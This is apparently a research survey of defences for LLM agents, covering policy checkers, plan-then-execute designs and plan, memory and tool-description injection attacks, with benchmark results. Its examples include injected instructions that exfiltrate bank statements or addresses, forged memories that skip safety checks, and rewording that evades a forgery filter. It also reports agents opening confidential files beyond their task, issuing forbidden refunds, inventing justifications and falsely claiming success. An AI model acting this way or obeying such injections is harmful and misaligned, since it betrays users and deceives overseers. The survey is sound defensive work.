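Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays the customer in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. They compared Agent-C with an unrestricted agent and two other safeguards, DynaGuard and AgentSpec. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each action against the policy in English. AgentSpec enforces hand-written rules, but its rules can't refer to the state of the tools. In the table, "kept" is the share of runs that obeyed the policy, and "done"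 is the share that obeyed it and also completed the task.

| Model | Safeguard | Retail: kept | Retail: done | Airline: kept | Airline: done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
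| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures are roughly what the proofs predict, so the "done" columns are more informative. In most cases, the agent succeeded more often under strict enforcement. Part of the gain comes from how success is defined, since an unrestricted agent that finishes the job after skipping a check scores nothing, while Agent-C can get the same agent to make the check. The gain is large for the weaker model and small for the stronger ones. Qwen3-32B took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds per task compared with 333 without a safeguard.

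Enforcing the rules did not make the agents competent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept every airline rule under Agent-C and still failed more than half of the tasks. An agent that does nothing also satisfies every *Before* rule.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in each domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, the customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card that paid for the order, and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt and attempted the refund anyway. Without a safeguard, it carried out the harmful goal in 5 of the 17 retail tasks and 2 of the 17 airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. However, the policy already prohibited every goal tested, and the attacker was always the customer, so the tests did not include prompt injection through a document or web page.

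### Rules nobody wrote

A checker allows whatever its rules do not exclude. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the third-quarter financial report to be emailed to the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails the summary. Another reads the report, notices a mention of an upcoming board meeting, opens the confidential board minutes and adds next quarter's budget plans to the email. A rule that the agent must read the report before sending the email would not stop the second agent, because it did so.

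This example comes from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often agents overstep when no attacker is involved. Its benchmark has 648 tasks. Each can be done within bounds but also offers several tempting ways to exceed them, such as using private data that would enrich an answer. The bounds are mostly professional norms that the agent has to infer. A human auditor checked 20 of the tasks, and none of the instructions contained an explicit prohibition. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents act when rules are missing than about whether they disobey stated rules.

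For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenario, the tools and at least five opportunities to overstep. Tool results contained a detail that made the next unauthorised step look useful, without instructing the agent to take it. Two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B, then attempted the task four times each. An automated filter accepted the task only if at least one of the eight runs made all the necessary calls and at least two runs overstepped. Tasks that failed were revised, and those that still failed after three rounds went to a person.

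Cao and colleagues tested 13 models from five families: Claude, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and MiniMax. These six show the range:

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
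| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The three models with the highest rates of overstepping did it persistently. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, each did so in about 83% to 86% of its attempts. Overstepping was also mostly avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without it. On another 5%, every successful run had overstepped.

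We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because the filter selected tasks on which models overstep. The filter may also have distorted the ranking. The two models used as probes have the highest rates in their families, as one would expect if the tasks suit their particular weaknesses. The auditor found a workable path within bounds in only 14 of the 20 tasks. On the other hand, the scoring misses any violations the designers did not list.

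Cao and colleagues emphasise that more capable models overstepped more. That holds across the 13 models, but after they controlled for model family and domain, models overstepped hardly more often in successful runs than in failed ones. The pattern might be due as much to how each company trains its models as to capability.

When Cao and colleagues had a model plan first, by splitting the work between a planner and an executor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent improvement came from the agent no longer completing the task.

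The study suggests which rules a deployer might be missing. Unnecessary data collection was the most common fault in nearly every model and tended to come early in a run. When agents widened the task or carried on too long, they usually did so in the second half. Cao and colleagues propose limits on early information gathering and a later check on whether the task is complete. A rule against opening the board minutes would have stopped the second agent, but it would also stop a user who has a good reason to read them.

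### Rules that say the wrong thing

Even when a rule exists, it may not match the policy behind it. The shop's policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this into a check that the payment method is the original one or has "gift_card" in its identifier. They call the translation faithful, but it does not test whether the card exists or whose it is. Unless another rule or the refund tool prevents it, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still pass Agent-C's check.

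The identification rule has the opposite fault of being too rigid. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode, but the rule as printed, which may be a simplified illustration, accepts only an email lookup. If enforced alone, it would shut out a customer who had given a name and postcode. The policy itself is also weak. Agent-C guarantees that the lookup took place, but someone who knows Sofia's email address can still pass as Sofia.

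A single translation mistake can make rules both too loose and too strict. Anand and colleagues use a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking and bans flights on routes under 500 km. If the translated rules don't tie each check to its route, a check on Toronto to Chicago would also allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal, and one route under 500 km would ban flights on every route.

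Models can now do much of the work of translating policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the retail policy into rules. With those rules, Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, exactly the same scores as with the hand-written version. But the customers in that test were honest, and a missing prohibition matters most when someone tries to exploit it.

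MENTOR adds a cross-check in which one model translates the manual into rules, a second writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program reports where the rules and labels disagree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the rules capture every requirement. Both models read the same manual, so they could overlook or misread the same sentence. A deployer would benefit from having someone who knows the procedure review the rules, particularly for actions the company can't undo.

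### What a refused agent does next

A refusal can lead to a good outcome. In the PayPal case, the agent under Agent-C declined the refund and passed the customer to a human employee. But Anand and colleagues found that agents told only that a call is blocked may keep proposing it and never finish. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the refusal matters. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen3.5-9B received an error in at least 70% of its runs but repaired no more than 2% of them, because the test results did not point to a fix.

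MENTOR therefore names a call that would bring the agent closer to finishing. It also has rules about what the agent must eventually do. An agent that checks the distance and then stops breaks no ordering rule but leaves the traveller without a ticket, so MENTOR does not let the run end until a booking succeeds. Anand and colleagues report that with this combination, small open-weight models complied better than unrestricted commercial ones. A deployer would presumably still need to allow some other ending, such as a handover to staff, when every permitted seat is taken.

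An agent can also get around a rule by making its condition appear true. The travel manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full. In Anand and colleagues' tests, agents without MENTOR often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. MENTOR refuses such a booking unless the trajectory establishes the reason. Part of that evidence is ordinary language, which another model interprets, so although MENTOR's check is exact, it depends on that model's reading of the request and the tool results. If one of those results is an email from a stranger, the stranger may be able to influence the decision without changing the rules.

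## A model that writes the plan before reading outside data

The procedures and rules that a deployer writes cover only the tasks the deployer foresaw. A planner model writes a new plan for each request, so it can cover other tasks too. In the plan-then-execute design, it finishes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this design with an assistant that can use a person's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description contains a hidden instruction to find the latest bank statement in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address.

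Many agents choose each step after reading the last result, a design known as ReAct (short for "reason and act"). Such an agent might proceed as follows:

1. The model reads the request and calls the calendar tool.
2. The day's entries, including the hidden instruction, join the request in the model's input.
3. The model chooses its next call on the basis of all that text. If it takes the hidden instruction for part of its job, it searches the mailbox and forwards the bank statement.
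4. It then sends John the schedule, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

With plan-then-execute, the run goes differently:

1. The planner reads only the request and writes two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to john.doe@company.com with the body left blank.
2. The executor runs the first call.
3. A model turns the calendar entries into the body of the email. It may read the hidden instruction, but it has no tool for searching the mailbox.
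4. The executor sends the email to the address in the plan.

In a blog post, Willison (2025) recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls whatever the model does next, including its tool calls. Under that assumption, an attacker controls every step after the calendar opens in the first run, but only the wording of one email in the second. The attacker could still insert a false appointment or a malicious link into John's message, so the design provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow integrity.

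The protection also depends on how the executor works. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, write that an executor can be anything from a simple loop to a full ReAct agent. If a ReAct executor had access to every tool, the plan would be only advisory. They recommend giving the executor only the tools that the current step needs, so that an agent adding up costs can't send an email.

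### How app descriptions can influence a planner

A planner usually needs to know which tools exist, and third parties may have written the tool descriptions it reads. Some AI systems, for example, let outside developers offer apps, which are tools described in ordinary language. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) treated such apps as untrustworthy in *IsolateGPT*, a system that runs each app in an isolated environment with its own model and routes all communication between apps through a central hub. One danger they considered was a ride-hailing app that makes the system overstate a competitor's fare. They reported that isolation stopped the attacks they tried without any loss of functionality.

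*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes three attacks that still worked against IsolateGPT. IsolateGPT's planner reads the user's request together with the app descriptions, then lists the apps that the system may use. In the test, the user wanted to know the fare for a journey, which both a legitimate app, MetroHail, and a malicious one, QuickRide, could calculate. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out. The planner followed it, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare, with no sign that the system had excluded a competitor.

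In this attack, a third party influenced the planner's list even though the planner finished it before any app ran. Finishing the plan before the agent opens emails and web pages is therefore not enough if the planner has read descriptions that an attacker could have written.

The other two attacks used QuickRide's output. IsolateGPT keeps only the planner's list of apps, and a second model in the hub decides which app to call next after reading the last result, so the system is in effect a step-by-step agent with an allowlist. In one test, a false warning from QuickRide made the hub stop before calling MetroHail and report a vague technical error. In the other, MetroHail returned a fare of $54, but text in QuickRide's output led the system to report it as $85. These tests show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would succeed.

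### ACE: planning without knowing which apps are installed

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. Its planner writes the steps for a user's request, such as emailing file.txt to a colleague, before any model reads an app description.

The planner reads the request and invents the "abstract apps" it would need. For a request to email a file's contents, these are a FileReader and an EmailSender. Each has a name, a description, and typed inputs and outputs, but no working code. The planner then writes the abstract plan, a short program that reads the file and emails its contents, in a restricted form of Python that allows conditions and loops. The planner may also receive a general description of the environment if it comes from a trusted source and contains nothing written by app developers.

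**The concrete plan.** ACE then looks for an installed app to do the job of each abstract one. It first discards apps whose descriptions are not similar enough to the abstract app's. A model then checks each remaining pair separately to see whether the installed app can do the job, and works out how to convert the inputs and outputs. QuickRide's description can therefore affect whether ACE accepts QuickRide as a match, but it can't exclude MetroHail or add a step to the program.

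**The information-flow check.** Before running anything, ACE checks where the data would go. Each piece of data has a set of labels, such as "financial" or "medical", and each app has a set of labels that it may receive, called its clearance. An app may receive inputs x₁ to xₙ only if

label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ) ⊆ clearance(app)

The app must have clearance for every label on every input. In an example from Li and colleagues, a plan loads bank details labeled "financial" and passes them to an email app that has clearance only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan. ACE also catches less direct leaks. A program could test whether a secret begins with 0 and store the result in a second variable, which would reveal part of the secret without copying it. ACE therefore gives the second variable the secret's label too. If no combination of installed apps passes the check, ACE stops with an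 error message.

The check relies on someone assigning the right labels and clearances. Li and colleagues also say they can't formally guarantee its privacy protections, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

ACE isolates execution by running each app in its own container, a sealed-off environment with only the data and permissions the app needs. A trusted program called the orchestrator passes data between apps and checks that each output has the expected type. When Li and colleagues repeated the fare attack on ACE, QuickRide returned instructions where the program expected a number. The user saw MetroHail's real fare and an error for QuickRide. QuickRide could still report a false price for its own ride, because a type check would accept any number.

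### How well ACE performed

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which one tool's output contains an instruction to use another tool. ACE never ran the attacker's app, whichever model it used. The design nearly guarantees this result, because no instruction in an app's output can add a call to a finished program. The score measures only whether the attacker's app ran, not whether an attacker could have corrupted the arguments of a planned call.

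On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. In each case, ACE selected the app because its description fitted the user's task. Li and colleagues do not count these as violations, which is reasonable for a test of prompt injection. But the cases suggest that a malicious developer can get an app into the concrete plan by describing it as something users need. ACE would then have to rely on its isolation and information-flow check to limit the harm.

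The InjecAgent results also show a drawback of planning without knowing which apps are installed. The table gives the share of cases in which ACE matched the expected app, the share of those that then ran without error, and the share of all cases that did both.

| Model | Matched the expected app | Then ran without error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
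| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

With GPT-4o, almost all the failures occurred because ACE did not match any of the abstract apps the planner had invented to the app that the task needed. A planner that could read the list of installed apps would presumably lead to fewer of these failures, but it would be open to the attack on IsolateGPT.

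InjecAgent's apps are simple simulations, and the test does not check whether their answers are correct. Li and colleagues therefore also used a LangChain benchmark that checks the final result. With GPT-4.1, ACE solved 95% of tasks that involved typing a word with a single tool, 80% of those with a separate tool for each of the 26 letters, and 85.7% of those that required looking up facts in a database. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's task descriptions to write the trusted description of the environment, which gave the planner some help.

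The cost rises with the number of apps, since ACE may have to compare every abstract app with every installed one. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about 1 cent when there was one tool and 27 cents when there were 26. The average time rose from 12 to 21 seconds.

### PlanGuard: comparing the agent's actions with a plan

An isolated planner can also work alongside an ordinary agent. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), the agent still reads outside data and chooses its own actions, while a separate planner writes a reference plan using only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. The plan is a set of expected calls, each with a tool and its arguments.

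PlanGuard intercepts every call that the agent proposes and compares it with this set:

- If the tool and arguments match an expected call exactly, PlanGuard allows it.
- If the tool isn't in the plan, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek", for example.

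Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2. They made the agent easy to attack by instructing it to carry out any command it found in a tool's output. The attack success rate was 72.8% without PlanGuard and 0% with it. Because of that instruction, the 72.8% figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary DeepSeek agent would obey an injection.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which PlanGuard blocks the agent. When PlanGuard required exact matches, the rate was 27% on the tasks paired with directly harmful attacks and 38% on those paired with data theft. When the second model judged the arguments, the rates fell to 0.97% and 3.28%. The paper gives an overall rate of 1.49%, which is lower than the simple average of the two.

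Comparing an agent's actions with a plan is weaker protection than executing the plan. In ACE, the plan is a program that determines each step, and app output is only data. Under PlanGuard, a model that has read the attacker's text still chooses each action, and the comparison ignores the order and number of calls. If the reference plan contains one $40 payment to Maria, an injected instruction to repeat it would produce another exact match. PlanGuard would allow the second payment, whereas a program containing one payment would make it only once.

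The model that judges a tool call's arguments is another weakness. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a field meant for a date or an account number. But the judge also reads the agent's explanation for the call, which is free text from a model that the attacker may already influence. InjecAgent does little to test this weakness because its attacks mainly call for tools that the user's task does not need, and PlanGuard blocks those calls without using the judge. Changing the account number in a payment that the user did request would be a harder test.

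PlanGuard's planner also reads tool definitions, so it could be vulnerable to the kind of manipulation that worked on IsolateGPT. PlanGuard's main advantage is that a developer can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent around a program. The agent can also adjust an argument during the run, as long as the judge accepts the change.

### Tasks whose steps are in the data

As the caterer's invoice showed, a planner can't always write the steps before it reads the data. *Trident* grades requests by how much they leave to outside data, from "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late," which leaves nothing, to "Do what Jane's email says," which leaves everything. The invoice request is in between.

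A plan that must be complete before the agent reads the email will either fail on tasks that depend on the email's contents or leave a gap. Gong and Deng acknowledge this for the request "Pay the bill in the email". Their planner can predict a payment, but not the payee or amount. Some systems fill such gaps during the run under rules fixed beforehand, and others write branches for several possible outcomes. The remaining option is to revise the plan.

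How much this matters depends on the tasks. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present Baya, a web agent that writes a complete program before visiting a website. They cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar websites, which found that none of the tasks needed steps taken from untrusted content. On 581 of these tasks, Baya succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a ReAct agent that could use the websites' programming interfaces and 55.1% for one limited to a browser. In a separate security test, no attack on Baya succeeded, compared with 16.2% of attacks on the ReAct agent with programming interfaces and 25.5% on the browser-only one.

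So planning first does not necessarily make an agent less capable, but Baya's environment was carefully prepared. Chow and colleagues documented each website's available operations by hand and filled in the missing ones, which also meant that no third party had written the descriptions the planner read. Baya was also slower, averaging 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the ReAct agents.

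Benchmarks built around unpredictable tasks give the opposite impression. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require planning during the run. An agent logging in to a website, for instance, might find that it needs a one-time code from the user's inbox. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which a model writes a fixed program before reading any data, completed none of the tasks with any of four models. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%.

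CaMeL also did badly on the 45 tasks in *Trident*, of which 43 leave part of the plan to the data. With GPT-4.1, it completed 7.4% of runs without an attack, and no attack on it succeeded. The fixed program was only one cause of the low completion rate. Across all 1,215 runs with that model, with and without attacks, CaMeL's data-flow rules refused a legitimate call in 574 because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, a model failed to extract information the program needed. In 22 of the tasks, the request already names the action, and the data only settles a condition or a choice. A program with a condition in it could in principle handle those, so fixing the plan in advance probably does less harm than the 7.4% suggests.

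None of these benchmarks is a sample of what people ask agents to do. Researchers' counts also differ for AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of six tasks that need a new plan or policy during the run, while *Trident* counts 20 that are data-dependent, a looser category.

### The case for replanning, and its risk

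Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans, even when there is no attacker and the request is clear. In one of their examples, a user asks for last week's sales figures from a billing service. The planner writes a call to an address the service has retired, and the call returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address and change the plan, but an agent bound to the original plan can only repeat the failed call.

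Their second example is an agent that must run a set of software tests and fix whatever fails. The outline is obvious, but each repair depends on the latest error message, and one repair may cause another failure. A planner could write branches for a few likely errors but not for every possible one, and an attacker might be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

Replanning lets untrusted data influence the plan again, which Xiang and colleagues call a "security paradox". *Trident* reports tests of Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for the task and updates it after reading tool results. When a user approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% without a defence. Progent lowered the success rate for every model, but attackers could still get the permissions they needed added to the policy.

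*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), four of whose five authors had worked on ACE, also argues for replanning, on the grounds that a plan covering every possible outcome becomes either too complicated to analyse or too permissive. But if the planner writes a new plan after each step from everything the agents have reported, the system again chooses each action from untrusted text.

The Kaer system restricts what its planner learns. It coordinates several agents, any of which may be malicious. In an ordinary system, a malicious coding agent could report that its step had failed and tell the planner to run a particular script. In Kaer, the agent can only pick a reason for the failure from a fixed list. The planner receives that reason and a list of permitted repairs, and software checks the revised plan against the user's policy before the plan runs. When one of Baya's programs fails,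 Baya similarly passes restricted error information back to the planner, but nothing from the website itself.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on tasks that require replanning. With two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, while Magentic-One, a system with no such defence, blocked 35.0% and 47.8%. Kaer completed about 65% of the tasks when there was no attack. Most of the successful attacks came through the agents' ordinary outputs, which Kaer passes on to later steps without checking whether they are true. An agent that falsely claims to have succeeded never triggers replanning.

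To handle the caterer's invoice, the agent needs to know what the email asks for, and a list of failures would not help because nothing has gone wrong. *Trident* lets its planner ask a second model about the email. The second model has no tools and can answer only from a fixed set of options. The planner might ask whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it. There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers, so an attacker who controls the email can steer the planner in at most six ways at that point. The system measures this influence in bits (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 here) and can stop a run that exceeds a set limit.

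The limit is loose in practice. The median run used between 19 and 26 bits on such answers, and even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 combinations. A single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. In the main tests, the budgets were so high that they never stopped a run, so the results reflect the system's other protections. *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, but only between 22% and 41% of the 18 tasks where the choice of actions depends on the data.

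Requests such as "do what this email says" remained the most dangerous. When the user approved every action the system asked about, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on these tasks succeeded, though the figures are rough because there were only three such tasks. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from the attacker's in these cases, because the user has told the agent to follow an email that contains the attacker's instruction.

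## An attacker who changes the plan after it is written

Even when a planner reads only the user's request and writes a sound plan, the agent may do something harmful. The program around the agent has to store the plan while the agent works, and anyone who can write to that storage can add a step. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, named this attack plan injection and tried it on two web-browsing agents.

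Enforcing the plan does not help, because the stored plan now includes the attacker's step. A program that follows the plan exactly would run that step every time. If the plan is only advisory, the model using it might still refuse the step.

### How Agent-E uses its plan

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program must send it everything it needs each time, including any plan it wrote earlier. The main target of the attack was Agent-E, an open-source web agent. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, describe how it works:

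1. The planner reads the user's task and splits it into a sequence of steps.
2. It hands the next step to a second model, the browser navigation agent, which starts afresh with none of the earlier steps in its history.
3. The navigation agent clicks, types and reads pages, then reports what it did or found.
4. The planner compares this progress with the plan, revises the plan if necessary and hands over the next step.

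The planner rereads the plan after every step, so a single insertion can affect the rest of the task. The navigation agent receives one step at a time without the history, so it has little basis for detecting a step that does not belong, and only the planner could reject it.

Agent-E discards the plan when the task ends, so there is no record of old sessions for an attacker to corrupt. Patlan and Hebbar had earlier worked on an attack that planted false entries in the shared history of ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, and redirected cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's wallets. Plan injection doesn't need a record of old sessions, because it applies the same idea within a single session.

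### What the attacker can change

Patlan and colleagues divide the input to an agent's model, which they call its context, into four parts: c = (p, d, k, h). Here p is the user's prompt, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, and h is the history. Agent-E adds a fifth part, the plan P. Let δ be the attacker's text, which the definition limits in size, and let ⊕ mean inserting it. Leaving out the paper's time indices, the two attacks are:

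altered web content: c* = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)

altered plan: c* = (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

In the first case the attacker's text arrives with material the agent has reason to distrust, while in the second it looks like the agent's own work.

The threat model assumes that the attacker can already write to the stored context but can't change the user's instruction, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues call this the weakest form of context manipulation, because it changes only one component. The assumption is still strong in another sense, because few people can edit the files of someone else's agent, whereas anyone can publish a web page.

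They suggest three ways to get that access: unprotected files on the user's own device, a cloud service that stores the context, and a malicious browser extension. They also cite a DeepSeek database that was found open to the public in January 2025, exposing users' chat contexts. The incident shows how carelessly companies can store such data, but plan injection requires changing the data as well as reading it.

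The researchers simulated a break-in by inserting the text themselves. For the web tasks, a model wrote each insertion after seeing the agent's current context. A real attacker who could write to the plan but not read it would have to guess what the user had asked for, and would probably do worse.

### Three kinds of inserted step

The attacks differ in how well the new step fits the user's task.

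- An unrelated step simply states what the attacker wants. If the user is looking for a recipe, a step that sends personal details to a website has no connection with the request, and Agent-E's planner usually drops it.
- A related step shares the task's subject. On the same recipe search, it might recommend a particular grocery app.
- Chained steps lead from the user's task to the attacker's goal through an intermediate aim that seems helpful. A recipe search could lead to nearby restaurants that serve the dish, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address. A further step then sends the address to the attacker.

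Each step in such a chain extends the previous one only slightly, so a planner that checks the steps individually may find nothing wrong until the data is gone.

### What happened in the tests

The first benchmark covered only Agent-E. It had four categories, in which the attacker tried to plant a factual error, steer an opinion, insert an advertisement or send out private data. Each category had 15 samples, and the researchers ran each sample five times. They tested chained steps only for private data.

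| Attacker's aim | Unrelated step | Related step | Chained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer an opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Plant a factual error | 0% | 18.7% | Not tested |
| Send out private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

Related steps also succeeded in 78.7% of the advertising runs. The results for opinions and facts differ because the agent can find the true population figure online when the plan contains a false one, but no web page can show that an opinion is wrong. Agent-E, for example, named a pop song as the most influential technology product.

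The 35.6% privacy figure does not fit the stated design. Fifteen samples run five times make 75 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 75 gives 35.6%. Sixteen out of 45 does, and 53.3% would then be 24 out of 45. If the privacy tests had only 45 runs, the gap between related and chained steps would be eight runs, which could be partly luck.

The second benchmark, however, supports the same ranking. It used 45 tasks on real websites from the WebVoyager collection, five from each of nine domains. The attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. The test also included Browser-use, an agent with no separate planner. A single controller chooses its next action from the user's goal and the stored history, so Patlan and colleagues put the attacker's text in the history rather than in a plan.

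Without defences, prompt injection and altered context both succeeded more than 80% of the time against both agents. The researchers then added two defences to the prompts. One wrapped web content in tags and told the agent to treat it as data, and the other added general safety rules. On Agent-E, these defences made prompt injection succeed far less often, but chained steps in the plan still succeeded 46% of the time. Against Browser-use, chained steps succeeded 63% of the time. Related steps succeeded less often, 20.6% of the time against Agent-E and 31% against Browser-use.

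The tags mark text from websites, so it is not surprising that they failed against an inserted step that did not come from one. The lower figures for Agent-E suggest that a planner gives some protection if it reviews its plan, but the two agents also differ in other ways, and the insertions went into different parts of their context.

All these results come from agents that ran on GPT-4o and used the smaller GPT-4o mini for browsing. Both models are now old. Patlan and colleagues mention early signs that models with stronger reasoning resist the attack better, but they did not test this systematically.

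### Forged memories and newer models

Research in 2026 has mainly been on long-term memory, where an agent stores facts, preferences and records of past work for later sessions. This research is indirectly relevant to plan injection because a forged memory, like an injected plan, reaches the model as information the agent already had.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) tests several attacks on the same models. The attack in the middle column below is the closest to chained plan injection, but the attacker's text is in outside data. Over several turns, the attacker links the user's task to a harmful action through plausible intermediate actions. In the last column's attack, hidden text in emails, code or product pages enters the agent's memory as a false user preference, which the agent retrieves later.

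| Model | One injected instruction | Chained actions in outside data | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 resisted both kinds of injected instruction far better than GPT-4o did, but was only slightly better at resisting poisoned memories. Neither kind of injected instruction ever worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but poisoned memories worked in 38.8% of cases. The memory attack used different tasks, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others, but the pattern would fit developers having trained their models to reject instructions in web pages and emails but not planted entries in their own memory. Subtler text in outside data could still work. Jiang and colleagues used content such as product descriptions to shift the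 agent's goal gradually, and succeeded 73.7% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 5.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model from OpenAI's low-cost tier. They added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first of several sessions, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in a later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After another model tuned the text to each memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

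The attack was weaker when the memory already held other entries. In runs that mixed several kinds of task and began with about 50 harmless conversations stored, the agent acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system it never did. This was mainly because the planted entry had to be among the few that the system retrieved. A step in a stored plan doesn't have to be selected this way, because the planner rereads the plan whatever else is in memory.

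An attacker can also forge a record that work has already been done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called FARMA. It adds false entries to an agent's log of its own reasoning that mark a required safety check as complete, then adds more entries that cite the first ones as precedent. Under this attack, an agent that imports patient records skipped validation in every trial, whether it used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents could see search results or product listings when they decided, and this competing evidence seems to have helped, much as checkable facts helped Agent-E.

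### Why asking whether a step looks plausible is weak

The attack's one obstacle is that Agent-E's planner compares each step with the user's request. A developer might try to strengthen this check by asking the planner directly whether every step makes sense, but a plausible step is poor evidence that the planner wrote it, because a good forgery is also a step the planner might well have written. The planner's only record of writing the plan is the text in its context, which the attacker has changed.

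The attacker can also keep rewording a forged memory entry until it gets past a filter. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, a filter that scores entries for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases and implausible claims of perfect consistency. It cut FARMA's success rate to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. They acknowledged that it gave little protection once they paraphrased the forgeries.

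Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, automated the paraphrasing. They gave a language model SENTINEL's list of warning signs and asked for notes that avoided them. The first batch got past their copy of the filter on all three models they tested, and the attack then worked as well as it did with no filter. The successful notes were ordinary statements that a source had been processed before, so a filter that rejected them would also reject an honest agent's notes.

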